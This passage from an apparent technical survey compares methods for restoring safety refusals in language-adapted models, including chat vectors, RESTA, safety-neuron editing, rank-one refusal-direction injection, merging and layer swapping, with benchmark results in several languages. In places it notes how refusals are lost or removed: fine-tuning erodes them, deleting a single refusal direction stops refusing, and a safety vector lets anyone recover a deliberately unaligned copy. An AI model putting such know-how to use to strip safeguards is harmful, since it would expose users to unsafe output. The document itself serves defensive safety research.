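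Halving the vector restored the Chinese responses, but the unsafe rate on insults rose to 47.5% and helpfulness fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Without SFT, this model got its refusals and nearly all its ability to follow instructions from the vector, and half the vector did not supply enough of either. Huang and colleagues tried only these two strengths and leave finding the best strength to later research. A value in between may work better.

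SFT in Chinese removes most of this conflict. A model that can already follow instructions in Chinese needs less from the vector, and adding half of it brought the unsafe rate down to 1.5%, with every answer in Chinese. This is the best result in the study, but the SFT model was already at 5.0% without the vector, so the vector removed only 7 unsafe answers out of 200 on insults and 18 out of 1,400 across all seven categories. The large improvement, from 66.0% to 7.5%, came from adding the full vector to the Traditional Chinese model. Nobody tested that model with half the vector.

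With SFT and the full vector, that model answered all the safety prompts in Chinese, while Chinese-LLaMA with SFT and the same vector answered only 48.1% of them in Chinese. A scaling factor that works for one language expert may therefore fail for another, even when both share a base model and a language. The factor also scales refusals, instruction following and the tendency to answer in English together, which is a good reason to look for a vector that carries only safety.

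It also matters whether training comes before or after the chat vector is added. SFT after the addition can change the same weights again, as happened to the retrained chat model. Huang and colleagues tried this order on a smaller Llama 2. Helpfulness rose slightly, from 6.33 with SFT alone to 6.49, but they report no safety test for it. Developers still train first and then add the vector, the order that worked best in the Chinese tests. *EstLLM* (2026), which adapts Llama to Estonian, adds a scaled chat vector to a model that has already had SFT and DPO.

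### Later tests on newer models and rarer languages

Huang and colleagues did not test safety in Korean. A Korean Llama 2 with the chat vector answered all the ordinary questions in Korean and scored 6.08 for helpfulness, against 4.15 for one with SFT. They also found that the vector preserved English well. A smaller Llama 2 trained on Chinese text and then Chinese instructions scored 1.64 on English questions. With the chat vector in place of the Chinese instructions, it scored 7.04, close to the original chat model's 7.91.

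The advice to do SFT first works only if the target language has instruction data, and many languages have hardly any. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) report that Aya, a large multilingual instruction dataset, contains 472 human-written examples in Burmese. They tested the chat vector without any SFT in Burmese, Amharic, Bengali, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. For each language, they added 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then continued pretraining on plain text, changing only the two outer vocabulary layers and the top two and bottom two layers between them.

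The safety tests were three English datasets translated into the seven languages. Two of them, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, measure whether a model assigns a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a hateful one. Models with the chat vector scored better on both than the original chat models. But so did chat models given the language training without the vector, so at least part of the gain probably came from better ability in the language. On the third, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Llama 3.1 with the chat vector scored 11 points below the original chat model. None of the three datasets tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

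The chat vector also failed to restore much of the models' chat ability. In another test on Qwen3 14B, models with the vector scored up to 41 points lower than the original chat model on following instructions in English, and up to 56 points lower on school mathematics. Refusals may have weakened too, since they come from the same post-training as these abilities, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not measure them.

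Yamaguchi and colleagues propose ElChat, which trains the chat model itself on plain text in the target language. It then merges the result with the original chat model by SLERP and copies back the original weights for the chat format's special tokens. On Llama 3.1, ElChat solved 58% of the English mathematics problems, compared with 33% for the chat vector. It also works when a company has released only the chat model, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. However, the chat vector often did better on the two hate-speech tests, by up to 6 points. They attribute this to the merging step, because the original chat model had the lowest scores on these tests.

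Results on general ability are also mixed. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) added chat vectors to two Qwen3 models that had been further pretrained in Cantonese. Compared with the official chat models, the average score was 3.18% higher for the 8-billion-weight model and 2.55% lower for the 30-billion-weight one, mostly because of lower scores on an English exam.

With this method, developers only have to do the expensive language training once. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 base models on about 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, and merged them with the official chat models. When a company releases a better chat model from the same base, developers can merge it with the old language model instead of repeating the training. The paper's tests cover language ability, translation and instruction following,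 but not safety. A new chat model also changes the vector being added, so a safety result for the old merge would not carry over to the new one.

### Scaling both vectors: Chichewa and Māori

Adding the full or half chat vector to a language expert leaves the language vector at full strength. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, a Microsoft project for languages with little text online, scale both, as in the two-factor form of task arithmetic:

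θ_new = θ_base + α(θ_chat − θ_base) + β(θ_L − θ_base)

In these terms, the best version of Chinese-LLaMA had α = 0.5 and β = 1.

Zamir and colleagues built language experts for Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and Māori, starting from the raw pretrained versions of Google's Gemma-3. The pretraining data totaled 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. One third was real text in the language, one third was English, and one third was English machine-translated into the language. A language model rewrote all of it for clarity and removed toxic material. For SFT, they used more than 700,000 examples per language, nearly all of them English or machine-translated. Translation supplied the instruction data that such languages lack, so the researchers could do SFT before merging, as in the best Chinese results.

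To choose α and β, they tried only pairs that add up to 1, so the merged models are weighted averages of Google's chat model and the language expert. Zamir and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and tested each Chichewa model with 4 billion weights on 12 benchmarks in Chichewa and 15 in English. The table shows some of the steps, with English instruction following, one of the 15, given separately:

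| β, share of the language expert | Chichewa average | English average | Mean of the two | English instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gemma-3 chat model) | 36.9 | 60.4 | 48.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.3 | 44.5 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 83.7 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 57.7 | 80.8 |
| 0.6 | 50.9 | 65.3 | 58.1 | 79.1 |
| 0.7 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 57.8 | 72.6 |
| 1 (language expert) | 50.5 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 64.7 |

They chose 0.6, which had the best mean, and used it for all their merged Chichewa models. On general ability, the model merged at 0.6 slightly beat the language expert in Chichewa and both original models in English.

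Safety played no part in this choice, since none of the benchmarks in the sweep measured responses to harmful requests. The mean hardly changes between 0.5 and 0.7. Choosing 0.5 would have lowered it by 0.4 points and raised the chat model's share from 40% to 50%. If refusals weaken as that share falls, 0.5 could have preserved more of them with little loss in the mean, but a developer would need a safety test at each step to know. Zamir and colleagues also did not try pairs with a larger sum, such as the full language expert plus half the chat vector.

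### What the English safety scores show

After choosing 0.6, Zamir and colleagues compared the original chat models, the language experts and the merged models on three safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias in answers to questions, ToxiGen deals with hateful statements about groups of people, and RealToxicityPrompts has the model continue a text and measures how toxic the continuation is. Higher scores are better on the first two and worse on the third.

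| Benchmark and model size | Gemma-3 chat | Chichewa expert | Chichewa merged | Māori expert | Māori merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, 4B | 59.3 | 48.7 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 55.4 |
| ToxiGen, 4B | 81.5 | 42.5 | 77.6 | 43.3 | 79.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 4B | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 | 5.87 | 1.53 |
| BBQ, 12B | 67.4 | 54.4 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 69.3 |
| ToxiGen, 12B | 86.2 | 60.6 | 86.5 | 60.1 | 86.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 12B | 0.21 | 4.26 | 0.85 | 4.36 | 0.85 |

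The language experts did much worse on safety than the chat models because they started from the raw pretrained model, which never had Google's safety training. Merging added most of that training's effect. For the smaller Chichewa model, it closed about 90% of the gap on ToxiGen, although the chat model's share of the merge was only 40%.

Zamir and colleagues write that the merged models closely match the original, Google's chat model. This is accurate for the larger models on BBQ and ToxiGen, where they did slightly better than the original. It is less accurate for the smaller Chichewa model, which recovered only about half the difference on BBQ. At both sizes, the merged models' toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts were about four times the original's, though still far below the language experts'.

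All three benchmarks are in English. They show that adding Chichewa or Māori by merging does not destroy the chat model's behaviour in English. But Zamir and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of people in Malawi speak English, so most of the intended users would write to the model in a language in which nobody has tested its safety.

English scores are a poor substitute for testing safety in the target language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. The model gave 6 unsafe answers in English, 149 in Japanese and 179 in Bengali. The merge could make the gap with English smaller or larger in Chichewa, since a better command of the language may help a model both to recognise a harmful request and to answer it.

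Even if translated, the three benchmarks would not measure refusals, because none of them includes requests for help with something harmful, such as breaking into a bank account. It is also unknown which language the merged models would refuse in. They answer ordinary questions well in Chichewa and Māori, and GPT-5 judged the larger ones about as good as GPT-4o. But they might still switch languages when refusing, since Chinese-LLaMA switched far more often on safety prompts than on ordinary questions.

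Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that merging is "unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own". They call for safety datasets in each language that cover harmful requests separately from bias and toxicity, and that include new material by local speakers as well as translations. They also suggest training a separate guard model, which checks messages for harmful content, for each language or small family of languages. They expect guard models to give developers more control than post-training alone, but training them requires the same scarce safety data that merging was meant to make unnecessary.

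## Isolating a weight difference that carries only safety

A chat vector mixes refusals with helpfulness because the usual training methods, RLHF and DPO, reward helpful and harmless answers at the same time. But a language expert tuned from a chat model can already follow instructions and mostly needs its refusals restored.

### Subtracting an unaligned copy

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) propose a way to separate safety from helpfulness in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* Instead of the raw pretrained model, they subtract a copy of the chat model that they deliberately trained to stop refusing. This unaligned copy is still about as helpful as the original, so the subtraction cancels most of the helpfulness and leaves mainly safety:

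δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

Their method, RESTA (short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic"), adds this safety vector to a model whose refusals have suffered from tuning:

θ_new = θ_tuned + γ δ_safe

The paper sets γ to 0.5 for every model. The reasoning is that tuning adds the new skill but also moves the weights some distance λ backwards along the safety vector, so adding γ times the vector reduces the shortfall to λ − γ. If γ is too small, the model stays partly unsafe, and if it is too large, the model may start refusing harmless requests. Nobody knows λ in advance, and none of the paper's benchmarks measures over-refusal.

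A second version first applies DARE to the changes that tuning made, dropping 30% of them at random and rescaling the rest, so that fewer changes interfere with the safety vector.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on Chinese instructions, Hindi instructions, English instructions, programming, and mathematics. The Chinese and Hindi sets had about 50,000 examples each, plus 50,000 in English to preserve the model's English. For each kind of data, they trained one model with LoRA adapters and another by full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They used one safety vector for all five adapter models and another for the five fully tuned ones.

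The RESTA paper introduces CATQA, a test set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 judged the answers. The original chat model had an unsafe rate of 2.2%. Tuning raised the average to 33.6% with adapters and 22.2% with full fine-tuning, and RESTA with DARE reduced these rates to 12.2% and 4.3%. DARE contributed little, since RESTA alone reached 13.2% and 4.7%.

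These results may overstate how well the method works, because Bhardwaj and colleagues used 100 of CATQA's own questions to make the unaligned copy. Three older benchmarks avoid this problem because they supplied no questions for that copy. On those benchmarks, the average unsafe rate of the adapter models fell from 18.6% to 5.1%. The fully tuned models also improved by a large margin, though the paper's figures differ. The abstract reports a fall from 9.2% to 1.5%, but the figures for the individual models average about 10.9% before the repair and 2% after it.

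The Chinese and Hindi models are the closest to language experts. The table shows their unsafe rates before and after RESTA with DARE:

| Model | CATQA | HarmfulQA | AdversarialQA | DangerousQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, adapters | 36.0% → 12.7% | 19.2% → 7.2% | 41.4% → 12.0% | 15.3% → 2.1% |
| Chinese, full fine-tuning | 28.9% → 4.8% | 12.4% → 2.6% | 31.3% → 7.7% | 8.7% → 2.2% |
| Hindi, adapters | 21.2% → 4.6% | 6.2% → 3.1% | 10.3% → 0% | 3.2% → 0.5% |
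| Hindi, full fine-tuning | 8.0% → 1.3% | 5.6% → 0.5% | 1.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |

All these questions are in English, so the table shows how the Chinese and Hindi models respond to English questions. Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated CATQA into Chinese and Vietnamese, with a human correcting the translations, but not into Hindi. The Hindi model's refusal rate in Hindi is therefore unknown, even though it has the best figures in the table.

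### Results in Chinese and Vietnamese

On the translated questions, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only the models tuned on Chinese and on English, using RESTA without DARE. The table gives the average of the two:

| Test language and training | Original chat model | After tuning | After RESTA | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, adapters | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.2 |
| Vietnamese, full fine-tuning | 10.2% | 45.5% | 24.1% | 21.4 |
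| Chinese, adapters | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% | 17.4 |
| Chinese, full fine-tuning | 15.3% | 51.9% | 27.4% | 24.5 |

These reductions are large, but the repaired models still answered harmful questions about two to three times as often as the original did. The vector, which came from English questions, also worked better in English than in Chinese. For the Chinese model with adapters, RESTA cut the unsafe rate from 36.0% to 15.0% on English questions, but only from 55.7% to 38.9% on Chinese ones.

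For both models, the figures after RESTA for Chinese questions with full fine-tuning match those for Vietnamese questions with adapters to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so either the 26.2-point or the 24.5-point fall may be wrong.

### The cost to language ability

In the same paper, RESTA only slightly reduced the models' performance on the tasks they were tuned for. Without DARE, it lowered their scores by a relative average of 2.4% with adapters and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The Chinese adapter model fell from 65.0 to 64.2 on a Chinese reasoning test where the original chat model scored 61.4. The Hindi adapter model fell from 41.5 to 40.6 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the original scored 35.6. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they can't measure whether the models wrote worse Chinese or Hindi after RESTA.

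A larger γ, which adds more of the safety weight difference, might have worked better. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for a Chinese model, the model's task score stayed close to its starting value up to γ = 1, while its safety on CATQA rose to about the level of the original chat model.

In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried RESTA on other models and got less encouraging results. They gave two models safety training with DPO and then tuned them on the same five kinds of data. GPT-3.5 compared each answer with one from the same model before its safety training, and a higher score means that it more often judged the new answer more harmless. The first model was WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, tuned with adapters. On CATQA questions, it scored 76.2 before tuning. RESTA raised the score of the Chinese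 version from 40.0 to 59.2 and that of the Hindi version from 25.5 to 49.5. RESTA hardly helped on BeaverTails, another set of harmful questions, where the model scored 52.8 before tuning. The Chinese version rose from 24.8 to 28.6 and the Hindi version from 8.6 to 9.7.

The second model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion weights, and Yi and colleagues tuned all of them. Tuning had raised its score on the same Hindi test from 32.2 to 39.9, and RESTA lowered it to 33.2, about what guessing would give. Its mathematics score fell from 15.1 to 2.9. The repair removed nearly everything the Hindi tuning had added, though it barely harmed Bhardwaj's larger model. As with the chat vector, a strength that suits one model may not suit another, so the repaired model's language ability needs its own test.

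Yi and colleagues suggest a more selective repair that learns which of the changes made by tuning harm safety and moves those weights back to the aligned model's values. The better of its two versions averaged 77.1 on CATQA across the five adapter models, compared with 52.1 for RESTA. With that version, the small Hindi model scored 40.4 on the Hindi test. Learning which weights to move back requires pairs of safe and unsafe answers and another round of DPO.

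### Editing only the units involved in safety

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* objects to RESTA because making the unaligned copy is risky in itself and because the resulting vector depends on which kinds of harm the data cover. Deleting the copy does not remove the risk, since anyone with the safety vector can recover the copy by subtracting the vector from the public chat model. The vector therefore needs the same protection as the copy.

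The second objection is that adding a vector to all the weights cannot target the units that matter for a particular language, and may therefore damage other abilities. The small Hindi model is a clear case of such damage. But the paper does not test RESTA, so it offers no direct evidence that its more selective method works better.

That method changes only a small set of units in the feed-forward parts, which the paper calls safety neurons. In a preliminary experiment, turning up the English safety neurons made models safer in other languages too, but by very different amounts. The sets of safety neurons also overlapped less between English and low-resource languages. If a harmful Bengali prompt produces a different pattern in these units than its English translation, making the pattern stronger does not make it more like the English one. The method tries to correct the pattern instead:

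1. **Find the safety neurons.** Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and compare how strongly each unit responds. A unit qualifies if the difference in its average response is more than two standard deviations above the norm for its layer, or if its responses to the two kinds of prompt are more than one standard deviation apart.
2. **Measure the gap.** Run harmful prompts in the target language and their English versions. For each safety neuron, record how far its response to the target-language prompt is from its response in English.
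3. **Solve for a change in the weights.** Choose the change that best closes this gap while hardly affecting harmless prompts.

The third step amounts to finding the change ΔW that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖X_h ΔW − D‖² + a‖X_s ΔW‖² + b‖ΔW‖²

Here X_h holds the inputs that reach the safety neurons from harmful prompts, X_s holds those from harmless prompts, and D is the gap from the second step. The first term measures how much of the gap remains, the second measures how much the response to harmless prompts changes, and the third keeps the edit small. The coefficients a and b set how much the second and third terms count.

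The method also limits the rank of ΔW, the number of independent directions in which it can act, so that it does not fit accidents of a small set of prompts. The problem has an exact solution. Without the rank limit it is

M = Q⁻¹X_hᵀD, with Q = X_hᵀX_h + aX_sᵀX_s + bI

where I is the identity matrix. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the best version of M with the permitted rank. The whole calculation takes one pass and no gradient training. It needs harmful prompts in the target language, which the researchers produced by machine translation, but no answers to them and no unaligned model.

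The researchers tested it on 313 translated prompts per language from StrongREJECT, a benchmark they had not used to compute the edit. The table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after it for three of their seven models:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | 61 → 27 | 9 → 3 | 12 → 5 |
| Vietnamese | 31 → 4 | 10 → 2 | 21 → 6 |
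| Japanese | 149 → 81 | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 |
| Thai | 69 → 30 | 22 → 4 | 27 → 12 |
| Indonesian | 104 → 38 | 19 → 5 | 21 → 6 |
| Bengali | 179 → 144 | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 109 → 115 | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 |

The edit made models safer in most languages, often more than halving the number of unsafe answers. It helped much less in Bengali, where the smallest model in the table still answered 46% of the harmful prompts. In Hebrew, both Llama models became slightly less safe. The method was meant for languages whose safety patterns differ most from English's, but the weak results in Bengali and Hebrew show that it does not yet work reliably for such languages.

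General ability barely changed in these three models. Llama-3.2-3B scored 32.8% on school mathematics in several languages both before and after the edit. A multilingual exam was no use for detecting damage to Llama-3.2-1B, because the model scored 26.5% before the edit and guessing among four options gives 25%. When the researchers removed one of the two components meant to limit side effects, Llama-3.2-1B's average unsafe rate rose from 28.3% to 68.6% and its mathematics score fell from 18.6% to 0.1%.

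They also compared the edit with MPO, which trains the model to prefer safe answers in other languages as strongly as in English. On average across all eight languages, the edit removed more unsafe answers than MPO on both Llama models but fewer on all five Qwen models. Using both usually gave the best result. In Bengali, for example, Qwen2.5-7B went from 98 unsafe answers to 25 with MPO alone and 11 with both.

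None of the seven released models was a language expert, and the edit corrected a gap between languages that they already had. Nobody has tested whether it can repair refusals lost in language tuning. It takes its target from the model's own response to English prompts, so it would presumably work best on an expert that still refuses well in English. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes Soteria, which selects attention heads instead of feed-forward units. Soteria keeps the heads that matter most across languages, and it also reduced unsafe answers in high-, mid- and low-resource languages.

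### Strengthening a single direction

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) proposes an even simpler edit, called rank-one safety injection. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. Rank-one safety injection strengthens the direction instead.

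They run 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts through the model, average the numbers at one layer for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the safety direction ŝ. They choose the layer whose direction produces the most refusals of harmful prompts without changing the answers to harmless ones much. Then they edit every weight matrix W that adds its output to the numbers passing between layers:

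W_new = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. For any input x, the edit adds α(w̄ᵀx)ŝ to the output, so it moves the output only along ŝ. The factor w̄ᵀx is the average of the entries in the unedited output Wx. It can be positive or negative, so the formula does not guarantee that the edit pushes the output towards refusal for every input, and the evidence that the method works comes from experiments.

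To see whether the direction carries over between languages, Abu Shairah and colleagues computed it once from English prompts and once from Arabic translations. The table gives the share of CATQA questions that each model refused, in English and then in Arabic:

| Model | Before the edit | English direction | Arabic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% / 71.8% | 92.7% / 86.7% | 92.0% / 84.7% |
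| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% / 98.0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% / 34.6% | 99.5% / 77.8% | 100% / 50.9% |

The English direction improved refusals in Arabic for all three models. For Yi-6B, which refused poorly in Arabic, it worked much better than the Arabic direction. Developers may therefore get better results by computing the direction in a language the model already refuses well in. Over-refusal rose only a little in larger models, but the share of harmless English instructions that Llama-3.2-1B answered fell from 99.2% to 95.9%. The cross-language test did not include harmless Arabic instructions.

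The method seems poorly suited to repairing a model after tuning. Abu Shairah and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless English instructions with LoRA, which lowered its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%. Editing the tuned model raised the rate only to 85.5%, but when they edited the model before tuning it, the rate after tuning was 98.6%. This suggests strengthening refusals before language training, the opposite of the order that worked best for the chat vector. However, the tuning was light and in English, and long pretraining in another language might gradually undo the edit.

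Taking the direction from a safer model may improve the later repair. A direction computed from the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 made Qwen2.5-14B more resistant to attacks than its own direction did. On one set of adversarial prompts, the 14B model's unsafe rate fell from 81.2% to 43.9% with its own direction and to 34.5% with the larger model's. A developer could compute the direction from the chat model before language training and apply it to the finished expert, but Abu Shairah and colleagues do not report trying this.

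### Merging back with the aligned original

The simplest repair uses neither harmful prompts nor a safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

θ_new = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_tuned

This is the same as adding the tuned model's task vector to the aligned model at strength λ, so with λ = 0.6 the merged model keeps 60% of each weight change from tuning. The method works if scaling down these changes reduces the damage to refusals more than it reduces the new skill.

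Farn and colleagues tuned three chat models on reasoning, medical advice, programming and the use of software tools. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one that did best on the new task, without considering safety. The clearest success was Llama-3-8B-Instruct tuned on medical conversations. Tuning raised its unsafe rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, from 1.2% to 38.9%, and merging lowered it to 4.1%. The similarity of its medical answers to reference answers, used as a measure of quality, stayed about the same (0.571 before merging and 0.574 after).

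Other cases improved less. For Qwen2.5-7B tuned on reasoning, the unsafe rate fell from 17.9% to 12.3%, compared with 9.1% for the original model. The merging formula also mattered a lot for the medical Llama, whose unsafe rate was still 24.3% with SLERP and 23.4% with DARE. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method, and only by task performance, so the SLERP and DARE merges may have kept more of the tuned model. Even a small safety test could have led them to a better λ.

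Farn and colleagues did not test multilingual tasks. The closest case is the Chichewa average by Zamir and colleagues, but their expert came from the raw pretrained model and they tested safety only in English. If an expert was tuned directly from a chat model, merging it back with that model takes little compute and is worth trying first. The main limit is that merging can only restore refusals the chat model already had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, was already unsafe in Latvian when Krasnodębska and colleagues tested it, so averaging a Latvian expert with it is unlikely to make that expert safe.

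## Swapping layers between two fine-tuned models

Layer swapping builds a model by taking each layer whole from one of two fine-tuned experts. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) devised it in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* for mathematics, not safety. They faced a similar shortage of data, though, because maths training examples are plentiful in English but scarce in languages such as Swahili and Telugu. They trained one copy of a model on English maths problems and another on general instructions in the target language, then combined the middle layers of the maths copy with the bottom and top layers of the language copy to make a third model.

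### Where training changed each expert

Bandarkar and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 30,000 to 40,000 examples, to make models expert in maths and others expert in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and Japanese. The language data covered tasks such as translation and question answering, but no maths.

They then compared each expert with the base model by calculating the average absolute change in each row of weights. For each weight matrix, they counted the share of rows whose average was above a small threshold. In the language experts, the attention parts changed most, especially in the first and last couple of layers, while the feed-forward parts barely changed until the last few layers. In the maths experts, the bottom 16 layers hardly changed, while both the attention and feed-forward parts changed in the top 16. These patterns were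 consistent across training runs and the four languages.

The size of the changes alone does not explain which layers to swap. In one maths expert, the top layer had changed the most, with an average of 56% of rows above the threshold across its seven weight matrices. A rule that kept the most changed layers would have kept this one, but the maths expert turned out not to need it.

Bandarkar and colleagues tested which changes from training the maths experts needed by undoing some of them. They first undid the smallest changes, but the maths experts had to keep the changes to 70% to 80% of their weights to perform as well, which left little room for a second expert. Undoing changes by position worked much better. The maths experts kept their improved performance when the researchers restored the base model's weights in the first five and last two layers. Earlier research and their own measurements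 had linked the outermost layers to language, so they replaced those layers with the language expert's.

### The algorithm

The user chooses how many layers to take from the language expert at the bottom (b) and at the top (u), and how many to average at the lower border (t_b) and the upper border (t_u). The averaged layers form what the paper calls transition zones. The merge then has four steps:

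1. Copy the bottom b layers and the top u layers from the language expert.
2. Average the two experts' versions of the next t_b layers up from the bottom block and the next t_u layers down from the top block.
3. Copy all the layers in between from the maths expert.
4. Average the weights outside the stack, such as the embedding and output layers.

The paper's printed pseudocode mistakenly joins the two conditions in its test for the middle layers with "or" instead of "and". Every layer between the two outer blocks meets at least one of the conditions, so code that copied the test exactly would never average any layers.

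For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Bandarkar and colleagues recommend taking three to five bottom layers and at most two top layers from the language expert, and averaging at most two layers at each border. Results were similar throughout this range. Telugu, the base model's weakest language, tended to do better with more layers from the language expert, while Japanese tended to do better with close to the minimum.

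### Results on mathematics

Bandarkar and colleagues kept the three best maths experts and the three best experts in each language, which gave nine pairs to merge per language. They tested the merged models on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that people had translated from English. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the mean over the four languages in the last column:

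| Model | Swahili | Telugu | Bengali | Japanese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 33.6 | 24.9 |
| Language experts | 24.7 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 |
| Maths experts | 29.5 | 20.1 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 32.7 |
| Averaging, best settings | 29.3 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Layer swapping, default settings | 32.4 | 22.7 | 37.1 | 38.5 | 32.7 |
| Layer swapping, best settings | 32.8 | 23.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 33.7 |

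According to the abstract, layer swapping beat the individual experts and other merging methods by 10% across the four languages, but the mean scores in the table show smaller gains. With default settings, layer swapping tied with the maths experts and scored 4% higher than averaging. With the best settings, it scored 3% higher than the maths experts and 7% higher than averaging.

The benefit was clearest in Swahili and Telugu, where the default swap beat both experts by nearly 3 points, or about seven questions out of 250. In Japanese, the maths experts did better than any merged model. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that their Japanese experts were weak and that English maths training already carried over well to Japanese. If safety training carries over in the same way, swapping should help most in languages where English refusal training carries over badly.

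Swapping looks more impressive when only the best models are compared, but that comparison favours it. The best swapped Swahili model scored 37.2, compared with 32.8 for the best maths expert. The swapped model was the best from nine pairs and several settings, while the maths expert was the best of only three, so the swapped model's score is more likely to be inflated by chance.

For Swahili, they also tried TIES, which scored 29.5, about the same as averaging. Both methods lost more of the maths experts' skill in English than swapping did. The mean score on the English problems was 66.2 for the maths experts, 64.7 for the default swap, 62.0 for averaging and 60.1 for TIES. The smaller loss from swapping is encouraging for safety merges, which also depend on keeping something the model learned in English.

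### Why averaging the border layers made no difference

Each layer is trained on the output of the layer below it. At a border in a swapped model, that output comes from a different expert, and the mismatch could cause errors. Bandarkar and colleagues added the transition zones to reduce this mismatch, but found no statistically significant benefit over using the maths expert's layers there.

They think the two experts' weights had not diverged much because training was brief. The we ​ights support this explanation. In the maths expert described above, most rows changed by less than 0.00001 per weight on average, while Yu and colleagues put the usual limit for SFT at 0.002. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also very low, at most 0.0000002. Bandarkar and colleagues expect that experts trained for longer or at higher learning rates would need transition zones.

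Safety experiments may already involve such experts. Shin and Hwang trained their Llama-based Korean expert at a learning rate 30 times the highest that Bandarkar and colleagues used for any language expert. They trained their safety expert at 100 times the highest rate used for the maths experts, although on only 2,000 examples. The result from the maths study may not apply to experts like these, so a developer who has them should compare merges with and without averaged layers.

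### Later tests on chat models

The first study used only one model, which had learned mostly from English text. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) repeated the maths experiment with four chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights: Falcon 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse. Qwen2.5 is strong in both Chinese and English, and Aya's developers built it for many languages. The target languages were Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, and each training set had about 80,000 examples.

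They also tested ways of keeping maths and language apart during training, which they expected to work better than combining finished experts. The table gives average MGSM scores over the four models and three languages:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original chat models) | 19.0 |
| English maths only | 19.6 |
| Target language only | 20.3 |
| Both datasets mixed | 20.4 |
| Both datasets in one run, each changing only its own share of the weights | 21.0 |
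| Two experts, each trained only in the layers it would contribute, then swapped | 20.4 |
| Two fully trained experts, then swapped | 21.5 |

Swapping fully trained experts did best, which surprised Bandarkar and Peng. The gains were small, at 2.5 points over the original models, partly because those models had already been trained heavily on maths. But the differences between methods were statistically significant overall. The result makes it less likely that swapping works only in models trained mainly on English.

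Surprisingly, it helps to train layers that will later be discarded. Bandarkar and Peng suggest that full training gives the model more directions in which to improve, so the layers that are kept end up with better values. They also cite evidence that small changes to individual layers act almost linearly, which would explain why layers from separate experts work together so well. Developers are therefore better off training both experts in full and then choosing the split, which they can change without retraining.

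Bandarkar and Peng also tested directly which layers matter for maths training. The four models averaged 78.4% on the English problems before this training. Training all the weights on English maths raised the average to 80.1%. Training only the middle layers, without the bottom eight and top four, gave most of that improvement, raising the average to 79.8%. Training only those twelve outer layers lowered it slightly, to 78.2%.

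The results also give some guidance on choosing experts. For language experts, general comprehension scores in the target language were a better predictor of how well the model would merge than maths scores in that language. For maths experts, English maths scores were the better predictor. The equivalent for safety would be to choose the language expert by its command of the language and the safety expert by its refusals in English, although these experiments did not include safety.

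### A 32-layer example with a safety expert

Suppose a developer has a Korean expert and an English safety expert, both trained from the same 32-layer chat model. One possible split takes the bottom eight and top four layers from the Korean expert and the 20 middle layers from the safety expert:

| Layers, counted from the bottom | Source | Weights |
|---|---|---|
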